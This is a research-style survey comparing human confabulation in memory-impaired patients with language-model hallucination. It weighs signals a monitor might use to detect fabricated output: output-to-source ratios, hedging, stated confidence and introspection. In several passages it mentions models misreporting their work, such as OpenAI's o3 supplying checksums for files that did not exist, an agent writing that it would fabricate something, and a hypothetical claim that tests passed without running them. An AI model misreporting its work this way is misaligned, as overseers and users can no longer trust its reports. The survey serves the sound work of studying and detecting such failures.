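p(correct | user's messages, model's earlier replies) < p(correct | user's messages)

It cites Huang and colleagues as confirmation, and they found this for arithmetic problems that arrived in pieces. But in their main comparison on real conversations, removing the earlier replies made answers slightly worse, so the inequality doesn't hold in general.

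Models can sometimes use more than the labels in a transcript to judge whether they intended an output. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. It usually called the word an accident. When the researchers first altered the model's internal activity so that it represented bread before the word appeared, the model more often said it had intended the word and made up a reason for it. Making the same change after the word had no such effect, so the model must have drawn on a trace of its earlier activity.

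This is the best evidence that the mechanisms are similar, because people also judge where a memory came from by the traces it left. The invented reason also looks like a secondary confabulation. But the researchers had to plant the trace artificially, and they described such abilities as "quite unreliable" in most of their experiments. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicated a related effect in two open models, in which the model notices a planted concept.

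A model can hardly recognise its own writing outside the conversation that produced it. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which of the ten had written each passage. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A monitor should therefore use the transcript to determine authorship rather than ask the model.

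### Is the parallel with Korsakoff's syndrome formal?

*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* makes the strongest claim for a shared mechanism. It argues that patients and models both produce output in one direction only, with no step that checks the output against reality, and it includes a table of five matching properties.

| Property | Claimed match | How well it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the output arises | Patients fill gaps using familiar patterns; models predict text piece by piece | Poorly. Gap-filling doesn't distinguish patients who act on false ideas, and models also produce true statements piece by piece |
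| Order in time | Patients don't review past events; models use only earlier text | Poorly. Earlier text includes the model's own draft and the session's sources, so a model can review both |
| Conviction | Patients believe the memory; the model's output is fluent and confident | Poorly. Fluency is a property of the text and doesn't establish belief |
| Verification | Patients need a carer; models need a fact-checker | Partly. Outside facts are often necessary, but they are for lies and honest mistakes too |
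| Root cause | Patients have damage to the hippocampus; models have an architecture without reflection | Poorly. The damage is often absent in patients who confuse reality, and models with similar architectures invent things at very different rates |

The table's second row also depends on the claim that a model can't revise what it has written. Although a model can't delete a word, it can correct itself in the words that follow. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything unusual, wrote the planted word "amphitheaters", and continued "wait, that's odd".

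*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* finds the same one-directional pattern in email and cloud file storage, so the pattern is too general to show that patients and models share a specific fault. A formal parallel should at least predict that something with a known effect on patients will have a matching effect on models, and the table offers no such prediction.

### Questions about things that don't exist

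In small studies, patients who act on false ideas weren't reliably more likely than other amnesic patients to answer fake questions. There is now far more data on models. Jung and Gonen made 62,411 names of nonexistent things by recombining parts of real names and discarding any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each thing existed, or asked questions that took its existence for granted. The table gives the percentage of invented technical terms for which a model neither declined to answer nor objected.

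| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

The figures for meaning probably overstate the problem. One of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a model could reasonably guess what it means. A model has less excuse for giving a date when the term was first used, and by that measure Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than its predecessor.

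These models answered without searching the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps, probably because it finds nothing under the invented name. A small model running on a device may not be able to search. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested one such model, already in use, on 110 questions with a false premise, and it answered 69.1% of them.

Questions about things that don't exist test models more directly than they test patients, because a model that gives the origin of a nonexistent term is producing the kind of ungrounded output one wants to detect. But these questions measure a model's general tendency to invent, and can't show whether it invented a particular claim in a particular session.

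Training may explain why models often accept that a thing exists when they would deny it if asked. Jung and Gonen cite earlier findings that training models to be helpful makes them less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. Motives can affect what patients say too, but patients haven't been trained on thousands of ratings of their answers. Users can trigger the same behaviour in models by mentioning material that isn't there. In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told models to use an "Examples" section that they never supplied. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro sometimes objected, but models often went along with it, and some scored better on arithmetic. The better scores don't show that the models imagined the examples, as the instruction may have helped in some other way.

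### What carries over

Clinicians compare confabulating patients with healthy people and with other amnesic patients. No model has an otherwise identical version that never invents anything, but researchers can instead compare the same model's answers to matched pairs of questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes building such pairs by replacing the real name in a factual question with a fictional one and leaving every other word unchanged.

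Unlike a clinician with a patient, researchers can also keep the whole transcript of a conversation with a model, replay it with one message changed, and record the model's internal activity as it answers.

The clinical lesson about hard comparison groups applies directly to models. The picture task worked much less well when the comparison patients had had the same kind of aneurysm as the confabulators. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a similar drop for an internal signal of unanswerable questions. The signal had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on a test set whose unanswerable questions differed from the others in vocabulary and type, but only about 0.7 on 1,000 real questions from a single internet forum, half of them with a false premise. Asking the models whether a question was sound did even worse, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.67.

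Another lesson is to measure excessive caution. One of Schnider's patients was so suspicious of the second run of the picture task that he said no to every picture. His confusion showed only after the examiners explained that recognising real repeats also counted. Similarly, the models that declined Jung and Gonen's fake questions most often also tended to decline more questions about real things. The study of the on-device model included 150 answerable questions as a control, and the model refused only 0.7% of them.

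Researchers should also decide which sessions contain inventions without using the sign they want to test. Otherwise the result is partly circular, as it was for orientation in Nahum and colleagues' study. If the people labelling AI sessions treat a solemn tone as evidence of invention, tone will seem to detect invention better than it does. These precautions apply however patients or models go wrong.

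Using the clinical signs themselves to detect ungrounded output would require a model's different failures to share a mechanism. In patients, damage to one system apparently causes confusion on the picture task, disorientation and acting on false ideas. No comparable mechanism links the failures of models. Chattaraj and Raj's models gave thousands of outdated values but almost never invented one, so a model's score on a test for outdated values is a poor guide to how often it makes things up.

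## Does a lot of output from little source material signal fabrication?

The case for treating a high output-to-grounding ratio as a warning sign is that a source can support only a limited number of factual claims. A model that keeps writing without new material should therefore eventually run out of claims that its sources support.

Suppose a user gives a model a 300-word note about a customer's complaint and asks for a full history of the case. The note contains 15 facts, and the model returns 6,000 words with 120 particulars about phone calls, names and dates. In general,

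unsupported claims ≥ all claims − claims the session supports − claims the model's training supports

A model can't learn the details of a private complaint from its training. At least 105 of the particulars therefore have no support, unless some can be inferred from the 15 facts.

However, the ratio compares only lengths, not these quantities. It uses the length of the output in place of the number of claims, and the length of the sources in place of the number of claims they support. Neither substitution is reliable. For example, a list of 20 different delivery dates takes up only a few lines but supports 190 statements about which of two deliveries came first.

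### Two sessions the ratio gets wrong

An invented example shows how misleading the ratio can be. Lengths are in tokens, the units of text that models process, often words or parts of words.

| | Session A | Session B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Summarise a set of reports | Write a program from a specification |
| Grounding input | 40,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Output | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
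| Output-to-grounding ratio | 0.05 | 40 |
| Invented claims | 10 | 0 |

Session B's ratio of output to source material is 800 times session A's, but all the fabrications are in session A. Any cutoff low enough to flag A also flags B.

The reports in session A could support a much longer summary, but the model can still write things that aren't in them. In session B, most of the output is correct code, which is instructions to a computer rather than claims about the world. The model learned the programming language in training, so it doesn't need a source for the language in the session.

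Comparing summaries only with other summaries and code only with other code wouldn't help a monitor with session A, because an accurate 2,000-token summary of the same reports would also have a ratio of 0.05. A summary's length depends largely on how long the user wants it to be.

The ratio also depends on how much text the tools produce. If the model in session B runs tests that print 9,500 tokens of progress messages, the ratio falls from 40 to 2, even though the messages may support only the claim that the tests passed. If the model instead writes "all tests passed" without running any, the claim hardly changes the ratio.

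### Do confabulating patients say more?

In Gilboa and colleagues' story-telling experiment, confabulating patients and comparison participants retold the same well-known fairy tales and Bible stories, which allows a fairly direct comparison of how much detail they gave. The confabulating patients didn't give significantly more details (P = 0.17), but a larger share of their details were wrong. Only the confabulating patients added significant numbers of details from other stories or of their own invention.

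The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference in how much people said. But one confabulating patient said little and still showed the same pattern of errors, so confabulation doesn't require a lot of talk.

The evidence on intrusions gives more support to using the ratio of output to source material as a warning sign, because patients who produced more right words also tended to produce more wrong ones. In the 1996 study by Schnider and colleagues, the number of intrusions correlated at 0.51 with listing words on demand and at 0.76 with delayed recall. With 12 more patients in the analysis, the correlation with listing words was 0.56.

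Patients with more intrusions also made fewer false positives when they later had to pick out the words from the list (a correlation of −0.61), so they were no worse at recognising what they had learned. But the 2012 study didn't replicate the link between intrusions and better recall, so this support for the ratio is uncertain.

The link doesn't extend to patients who act on false ideas. They neither recalled more words nor listed more on demand than the other amnesic patients. The patient the researchers judged most severe was the 58-year-old woman who packed her suitcase to go and feed her little boy. She confabulated freely in conversation, but she produced no intrusions and did very badly at listing words.

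Patients can also say a lot from little memory without confabulating. Miller, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Human hippocampal CA3 damage disrupts both recent and remote episodic memories*, interviewed 16 people with memory loss after inflammation had shrunk part of the hippocampus. The patients used an average of 6,628 words to describe events from five periods of their lives, compared with 6,103 for healthy people (P = 0.56). They gave fewer details of particular events than healthy people did for every period except early childhood.

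These patients gave about as many general facts and comments as healthy people and were no more likely to wander off the subject. They used more words for each detail of an event, so a ratio of words to remembered details would wrongly flag them. But they are only a rough comparison for Nahum's patients, because their memory loss was much milder on standard tests. The interview scores also measured how much detail people gave, not whether it was true.

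### Longer answers from models

The length of a model's answer gives some indication of its accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on about 11,600 short factual questions. The models received no documents and had little more than the question to work from, so the ratio of output to source material depended almost entirely on the length of the answer.

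Wrong answers tended to be longer. The length of a single answer predicted whether it was wrong with an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, about as well as intrusions separated Nahum's patients. Averaging the lengths of several answers to the same question raised the AUROC to 0.72 and 0.71. A much more elaborate method, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, reached 0.77 and 0.73.

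These figures probably overstate how well length detects invention. The study counted refusals as hallucinations, and a polite refusal can easily be longer than a correct answer of one name. Correct answers to such questions are also short, so a long answer is more unusual than it would be in an ordinary session. The researchers caution that long answers can be accurate.

A longer answer can contain more errors because it makes more claims, or because a larger share of its claims are wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured that share in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, split each biography into individual facts, and checked them against Wikipedia and Google.

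The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose a 100-word biography contains 20 facts and a 500-word one contains 100:

| | 100 words | 500 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts (assumed) | 20 | 100 |
| Share wrong | 5.5% | 9.5% |
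| Expected errors | 1.1 | 9.5 |

At the shorter biography's error rate, 100 facts would include 5.5 errors. So 4.4 of the 8.4 extra errors come from making more claims, and the other 4.0 come from the higher error rate. Length therefore predicts the number of errors in these biographies fairly well, but it is a poor guide to whether any one claim is wrong, because more than nine in ten facts were correct even in the long biographies.

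The automatic checker also disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 11% of the 786 facts in a test, which is more than the error rate rose. If longer biographies contain more obscure facts, the checker may fail to find support for some true ones, which would make the rise look larger than it is.

### Running out of things to say

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline, including that early errors cause later ones. They changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, for example giving Harrison Ford's date of birth as July 14, 1943, rather than July 13, 1942, and let the model continue. In the rest of the biographies, 91.2% of facts were correct, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was unchanged.

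This is fairly weak evidence about long sessions, because few other claims in a biography depend on a wrong birthday, whereas more can depend on the shop owner's 14-day limit.

A second explanation was that models become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. The researchers had GPT-4o write a section on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words barely changed the share of correct facts in the second, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%.

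The results support the third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it knows well. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and another 400 about their career, 86.0% of the facts were correct. When it divided each 400-word answer between the two topics, 88.3% were correct. Other pairs of topics gave similar results. GPT-4o's biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru are an example of the overall decline. In the 100-word version, Kakru became chief justice in Andhra Pradesh in February 2010, but the 200-word version wrongly gave the year as 2009.

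This supports the idea behind the ratio, that a model has limited information to draw on. But here the model ran out of its own knowledge, which doesn't appear in the transcript. The prompt was about equally short whether the model knew a great deal about the person or almost nothing, so the same ratio could be harmless in one case and a bad sign in the other.

### More source material doesn't always help

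If a high ratio of output to source material signals fabrication, giving a model more source material should reduce it. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on document collections of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Software generated the documents from a database, so the right answers were known. Some questions were about people or things absent from the documents, or about details that a document left out.

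The table gives the percentage of these questions to which a model invented an answer, using whichever settings gave its lowest rate.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | Not tested |

All 11 models tested at every length invented more answers with 200,000 tokens than with 32,000. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate of invented answers rose in 19 of 26 models and fell in the other seven. Three of those seven were weak models that also became much worse at finding facts in the documents.

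The ratio of output to source material moved in the opposite direction. Based on Roig's token totals, the models wrote about one token for every 99 they read in the shortest condition and one for every 193 in the longest. This comparison is rough because the totals cover different sets of models. Still, a monitor relying on the ratio would have ranked the longest sessions as the least likely to contain fabrication.

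The added documents contained nothing about the missing people and things, so they gave the model more to search without supporting an answer. The study therefore shows why a measure that counts all source text equally can mislead, but it doesn't show that relevant sources do harm. All the models tested are well behind today's leading ones, which may handle long documents better.

Skill at using sources doesn't stop a model from inventing answers either. At its most accurate settings with 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about a single document, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer.

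*Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2025) varied how much support a prompt gave for the answer while keeping prompt length constant. Each prompt contained four passages, and the number that supported the answer varied at random from zero to three. Increasing that number from zero to three reduced hallucination by 17.6 percentage points. The share of questions the model attempted rose by 37.5 points, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose by 45.6 points. A ratio based on length would not have reflected this change in support.

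### Count claims, and leave out the model's own text

Counting unsupported claims directly would be a better measure. If the summary in session A makes 80 factual claims, its ten inventions are 12.5% of them, while session B has none. The number of inventions matters as well as the share, because adding 720 well-supported claims would reduce the share to 1.25% without removing any of them.

Counting claims takes more work than counting tokens because a person or program must split the text into claims and find support for each one. Zhao and colleagues' checker took about seven minutes and cost seven cents per biography, and a long session could contain far more claims than a biography.

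A monitor should not count the model's own text as source material. Suppose a model receives 500 tokens of source material and then writes 5,000 tokens in each turn. After ten turns, the ratio of output to source material is 50,000/500, or 100. If the monitor counts the first nine answers as sources for the tenth, it gets 50,000/45,500, or about 1.1. This mistaken ratio gets closer to 1 with each turn, so the session looks increasingly well grounded even though the model has received nothing new.

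When an agent writes notes to a file and opens the file later, the notes are easy to mistake for source material because they arrive as a tool result. They support a claim only if the agent took them from a real source. A user who repeats something the model wrote doesn't add independent support, either.

Chlon and colleagues propose a different kind of ratio, based on information rather than length. It compares a measured amount of information with the amount the model needs before it should answer:

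required information = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the desired reliability, and q is the lowest probability of success the model gives when the same evidence appears in different orders. A desired reliability of 95% requires 1.99 units if q is 10% and 3.52 if q is 2%. With 2.0 units measured, the ratio of measured to required units is about 1.00 in the first case, so the model answers. In the second it is 0.57, so the model declines or looks for more evidence.

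Measuring the available information is difficult because it requires a reference for the right answer, such as a database or a test that the answer must pass. In a trial on 528 questions, the researchers used the correct labels as the reference. The model declined about 24% of the questions. At most 0.7% of the answers it gave were hallucinations by the study's definition, but only 80.5% of the answers were correct. We can infer little from this result about an ordinary session, in which a monitor doesn't have the correct answers.

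### Keep the prompt and swap the evidence

Another approach is to test whether the source material makes any difference to what the model writes. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, give models identical prompts with and without the relevant evidence. Their index is the fraction of a model's hallucination that the evidence removes:

HDI = (hallucination without evidence − hallucination with evidence) / hallucination without evidence

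In a hypothetical example, 8% of each of two models' claims are unsupported when the model has the evidence. Without the evidence, the share rises to 80% for the first model and 12% for the second. The first model's index is (80 − 8)/80, or 0.90, and the second's is (12 − 8)/12, or 0.33. An ordinary test that always supplies the evidence would give them the same score.

A low index isn't necessarily bad, because a model may decline to answer when it has no evidence, which leaves little hallucination to remove. But the index may also be low because the model writes much the same thing with or without evidence, which suggests that it ignores the evidence. Gonehal and colleagues distinguish these cases by measuring how much the two outputs overlap in meaning.

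The researchers tested four models on 119 lung cancer cases and used another model to judge whether the claims were supported. The models' scores for supported claims when given evidence were fairly close, from 81.9% to 93.2%, but the index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. GPT-5.4 mini had a low index because it often declined to answer without evidence, and its outputs with and without evidence overlapped by only 3.2%.

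The index also reversed the ranking of two Gemini models. With evidence, 93.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims had support, compared with 81.9% for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Without evidence, Gemini 2.5 made unsupported claims in 64.8% of cases and Gemini 3 in 91.5%. Gonehal and colleagues treat the reversal as a correction to the safety ranking, but this is debatable because a doctor who always supplies the evidence would still get fewer unsupported claims from Gemini 2.5. The index is more useful for testing whether a model depends on its sources than for choosing the most accurate model.

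The index describes a model across many cases, but the same method could help check a single claim. In the shop owner's session, a monitor could replay the first question without the contract. If the model still answered "14 days", the contract probably wasn't the source of the figure. If the monitor instead replaced the contract with one that gives a 30-day limit, an answer of "30 days" would show that the model can use a limit when the contract contains one, but it wouldn't show where the original 14 days came from.

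A monitor would need to run the question several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt is the same. It would also need to allow for accurate knowledge from training, which can appear in the output with or without the source.

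## Do changes in wording, tone or expressed confidence reveal fabrication?

Any reader can notice that a model has started to sound different, whereas counting claims takes work. The idea that a change of register reveals fabrication is often confused with two others. One is that a model drops hedges such as "probably" or "might" as it starts to present a guess as fact. The other is that a model's stated confidence, as in "I'm 95% certain", tells a reader how far to trust it.

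In the shop owner's session, changes in wording, tone or expressed confidence would not have revealed the fabrication. The model stated the invented 14-day limit in plain language, with no hedge that it could later drop and no statement of confidence. Its register changed only when the owner asked for a formal letter.

### Most confabulations sound ordinary

In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte argue that an observer who doesn't know a patient's circumstances can't spot most confabulations. They compare how two patients described the start of their illness. CA, the 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, said a sore throat had kept her off school. CD said she woke up with a strong headache, began throwing up and couldn't keep her eyes open.

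The wording does not show which patient is confabulating. A listener needs to know that CA is far too old to be missing school, and that CD was 33 and had herpes meningitis, which often begins with a headache, vomiting and sensitivity to light.

Even a doctor can miss a confabulation. MG, the patient who claimed to have come to the hospital with a friend, told the radiologist that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had neurological problems too and had sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing. Another patient, MB, tried to leave his hospital room for an errand that sounds ordinary. He said that he had to buy clothes and that a taxi was waiting downstairs.

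Fewer than 5% of confabulations in these researchers' studies were bizarre, so a listener who flagged only bizarre statements would miss more than 95% of confabulations. Bizarreness might be more useful for identifying patients who confabulate than for identifying single confabulations. In Dalla Barba and colleagues' year-long study, patients gave about 36 confabulated answers each at the first testing. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being bizarre, 84% of the patients would give at least one bizarre answer (1 − 0.95^36). But bizarre answers probably cluster in a few patients, like the man who believed he was a spy, so the real share is likely to be much lower.

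The rate may also depend on which forms of confabulation a study includes. Bernecker regards intrusions and momentary confabulations as often coherent and commonplace, and questionnaires mostly elicit momentary ones. Confabulating patients accept implausible events presented in recognition tests, but they seldom volunteer any.

### Patients are confident when they are wrong

Patients with frontal damage typically tell their false stories with conviction, according to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*. The review suggests that Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron bar through his frontal lobes in 1848, may have been one of these patients. Gage's mother said that he entertained his nephews and nieces with tales of escapades that had no basis in reality. But he might have sounded the same if he had been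 knowingly making up the stories to amuse the children.

Gilboa and colleagues measured confidence in their recognition tasks. People in the comparison group were less confident about the story details they got wrong than about those they got right, while confabulating patients were about equally confident in both. A listener can therefore use confidence to pick out the doubtful parts of a healthy person's account, but not those of a confabulating patient's, where this help is most needed. Equal confidence in right and wrong details could itself be a sign of confabulation, but an examiner can see it only by knowing which details are wrong.

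### Why lie detection doesn't transfer

Researchers have spent decades looking for signs of lying in people's wording. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) describes the main theories. Liars may avoid the word "I" to distance themselves from the story. They may keep it short and simple because inventing takes effort, and they may leave out details that someone could check. True accounts should contain more sights, places and times, because they come from experience.

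Changes in wording, tone or expressed confidence are weak signs even of lying. People who judge by intuition usually detect lies little better than chance. In one experiment, however, people who relied only on how detailed a story was reached 59–79% accuracy.

In *Analysing Deception in Witness Memory through Linguistic Styles in Spontaneous Language* (Solà-Sales, Alzetta and colleagues, 2023), 48 volunteers read a short account of a robbery and described it as if they were witnesses, first truthfully and then accusing the wrong person. The true versions were longer and had more details and more admissions of gaps in memory. Because the true version always came first, some of the difference may come from retelling the story. Earlier studies disagree about whether liars admit gaps less often. A review of 120 samples found that they do, but in Italian court hearings, false testimony contained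 more expressions of poor memory.

All these theories assume that the speaker knows the truth and is trying to hide it. A confabulating patient isn't hiding anything, so has no reason to keep the story short or avoid details that a relative could check. In Gilboa and colleagues' storytelling experiment, the patients gave about as many details as other people did.

Some of the markers of lying in people are reversed in models. Lies tend to be short, but Llama's and Mistral's wrong answers to factual questions tended to be longer than their right ones. Liars avoid checkable details, whereas OpenAI's o3 supplied checksums for files that didn't exist, and models often invent web addresses and citations. AI Village agents came closer to lying when they wrote that they would fabricate something. Even then, a liar's habits come from mental effort and fear of exposure, and it isn't clear that a model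 has anything similar.

### Inventions in the right vocabulary

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) tests how much a program can learn from an answer's wording. It uses sentence encoders, which turn each text into a point on a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. An encoder learns to place texts with similar subjects and vocabulary close together, whether or not the texts are true.

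Marín uses this property to predict which errors an encoder can detect. If a model ignores the document it was given and falls back on the words of the question, its answer should lie closer to the question than to the document. The semantic grounding index measures this:

SGI = angle between answer and question / angle between answer and document

A value below 1 suggests that the model ignored the document. An answer with foreign content, such as an invented institution, should lie away from the region of sound answers to that question. But a wrong fact in an otherwise normal answer shouldn't stand out. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit equally well into a sentence about the capital of Australia.

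To test these predictions on realistic material, Marín built a set of 212 pairs of answers in nine fields, including medicine, finance and programming. In each pair, one answer came from authoritative sources and a non-expert wrote the other from memory. The two differ in length by no more than 20%, so readers can't identify the invented answer by its length.

Some fabricated answers use the language of the field but get the facts wrong. An answer about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, invents a 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory withdrawals at 65, but every term in it belongs to financial regulation. An answer about a command in the database language SQL is written like a typical explanation but misdescribes what the command does. An answer about CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA, does shift in vocabulary. It describes the correction of misfolded proteins instead, using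 words from a neighbouring branch of biology.

The main test counts how often the true answer in a pair is closer to the question than the invented one. Random guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover results from four encoders.

| Who wrote the inventions | Pairs in which the true answer was closer |
| --- | --- |
| A person, from memory | 69–78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to write false answers to the same questions | 73–76% |
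| ChatGPT, for HaluEval, an older test set | 88–97% |

Marín attributes the high scores on HaluEval to traces left by the instruction to write something false. The middle row is evidence against this, because Claude had a similar instruction and its inventions were about as hard to detect as the person's. HaluEval's true and false answers are much less alike than those in the new set, so the difference in scores may come from how HaluEval was built. Either way, a detector that scores 95% on HaluEval will probably do much worse on ordinary inventions.

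The true answer was closer in only 56.9% of pairs in fields where answers follow a template, such as programming, but in 87.8% of pairs in fields that describe how the world works. This is the best evidence that register can reveal invention, since borrowed vocabulary does seem to expose some invented answers. But the test compares two answers to the same question, and someone reading a session normally has only one. All the human inventions also come from one English-speaking writer, whose habits may not be typical.

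Judging answers by their wording can be worse than guessing. TruthfulQA pairs each of its 817 questions with a true answer and a common misconception. The false answers were closer to the questions than the true ones, and the same measure of closeness had an AUROC of 0.365, where guessing would score 0.5. A standard program that judges whether one text follows from another scored lower, at 0.311, because it rated confident misconceptions above careful true answers.

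A classifier trained on TruthfulQA's answers did better, reaching 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged than the false ones. A monitor trained on them could flag short, plain statements even when they are true.

Marín also designed a measure for foreign content, which compares the direction from a question to its answer with the average direction in verified pairs. It had an AUROC of about 0.70 on expert-checked claims, compared with 0.45 for the standard program. It scored only 0.535 on TruthfulQA, as Marín had predicted for wrong facts in a normal frame. The 14-day limit in the shop owner's session is an error of this kind, since a contract could easily contain such a limit.

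### Missing hedges are a poor sign

If models hedged whenever they guessed, readers could at least trust the unhedged statements. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models hedge when they guess. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with the key information removed. For example, a question about the tribe of the Apache leader Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that answers the shortened version has to guess who the chief is.

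The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the shortened questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. The table shows how often they hedged across both versions.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 24.7% | 11.1% |
| Not hedged | 75.3% | 88.9% |

A hedge is a weak sign of error, with an AUROC of 0.56. Flagging every answer without a hedge would catch 75.3% of the wrong answers but also flag 88.9% of the right ones, which is worse than flagging answers at random. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

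The models' wording hardly changed when they guessed. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing information or said what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to shortened questions. Emphatic words such as "definitely" appeared in about 2% of wrong answers, so most errors were in plain, neutral sentences.

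The models were instructed to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The two raters also agreed only moderately at first on what counted as a hedge (0.498, where 1 is perfect). They reached perfect agreement after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers, but the first figure may better reflect how hard hedges are to classify.

Models also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that expressions of certainty and doubt are common in models' answers but don't reliably match how certain the model is. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and use words such as "surely" to persuade. Models learn from text that people wrote for these purposes. A model may stop hedging because it was asked to be brief or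 is writing a sales pitch.

### When a guess hardens into fact

A claim that loses its hedge during a session is a more specific sign of fabrication than one that never had a hedge. If a model writes that a contract's limit is "probably" 14 days and later that it "is" 14 days, a reader can look for what changed in between. Dropping the hedge was right if the model had opened the contract and found the limit there, but unjustified if it had received no new information.

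There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Helpfulness vs Epistemic Reliability in LLMs*, a post on the forum of the AI platform Hugging Face, describes three long conversations about starting a business from home. Gemini first acknowledged that no academic literature supported the proposed method, but later gave article titles and authors that the poster couldn't verify. GPT built technical and legal advice on a speculative idea. Claude challenged unsupported claims throughout.

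The post has one conversation per model, so it can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is. GPT's conversation is also a difficult case for the proposed sign, because the model often kept its cautious wording while relying more and more on the speculative idea. A monitor that checked only for disappearing hedges could have missed this.

The sign also can't detect claims that were never hedged, and Sadi and colleagues' results suggest that most errors are unhedged. For example, Claude Mythos 5's untested claim about the stored credentials was unhedged from the start.

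### Stated confidence

A user can ask a model to give a confidence rating instead of inferring confidence from its wording. Researchers assess these ratings by their calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% confidence are correct.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested calibration in conversations that gradually supplied more clues. In one game, a model received hints about a city, such as its continent and climate, and after each hint it guessed the city and stated its confidence. Llama 3.1 70B was right 18.6% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 65.5 percentage points. All four models tested were badly calibrated.

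Confidence should rise after a useful hint, but it might also rise because the conversation has gone on longer. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced some hints with an uninformative exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes."

In a similar game about objects, Qwen2.5 72B's average stated confidence rose from 77.9% to 87.5% after a real hint and to 81.3% after an empty one. So about a third of the increase could have come from having another turn. This wasn't a general pattern, and many of the changes after empty hints were small enough to be due to chance. Stated confidence also sometimes moved the wrong way. In the city game, Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell from 68.9% to 59.6% after real hints.

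When Llama 3.1 70B got a summary of the city clues instead of the conversation, its stated confidence rose from 80.6% to 87.7% without a matching gain in accuracy. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B became less confident with the summary. When software replaces a long session's history with a summary, a change in stated confidence may therefore come from the new format rather than new evidence.

Pressure from a user can worsen a model's calibration. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three small models three sets of questions, then sent messages trying to talk them out of their answers. The calibration of stated confidence worsened in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 22 to 42 percentage points.

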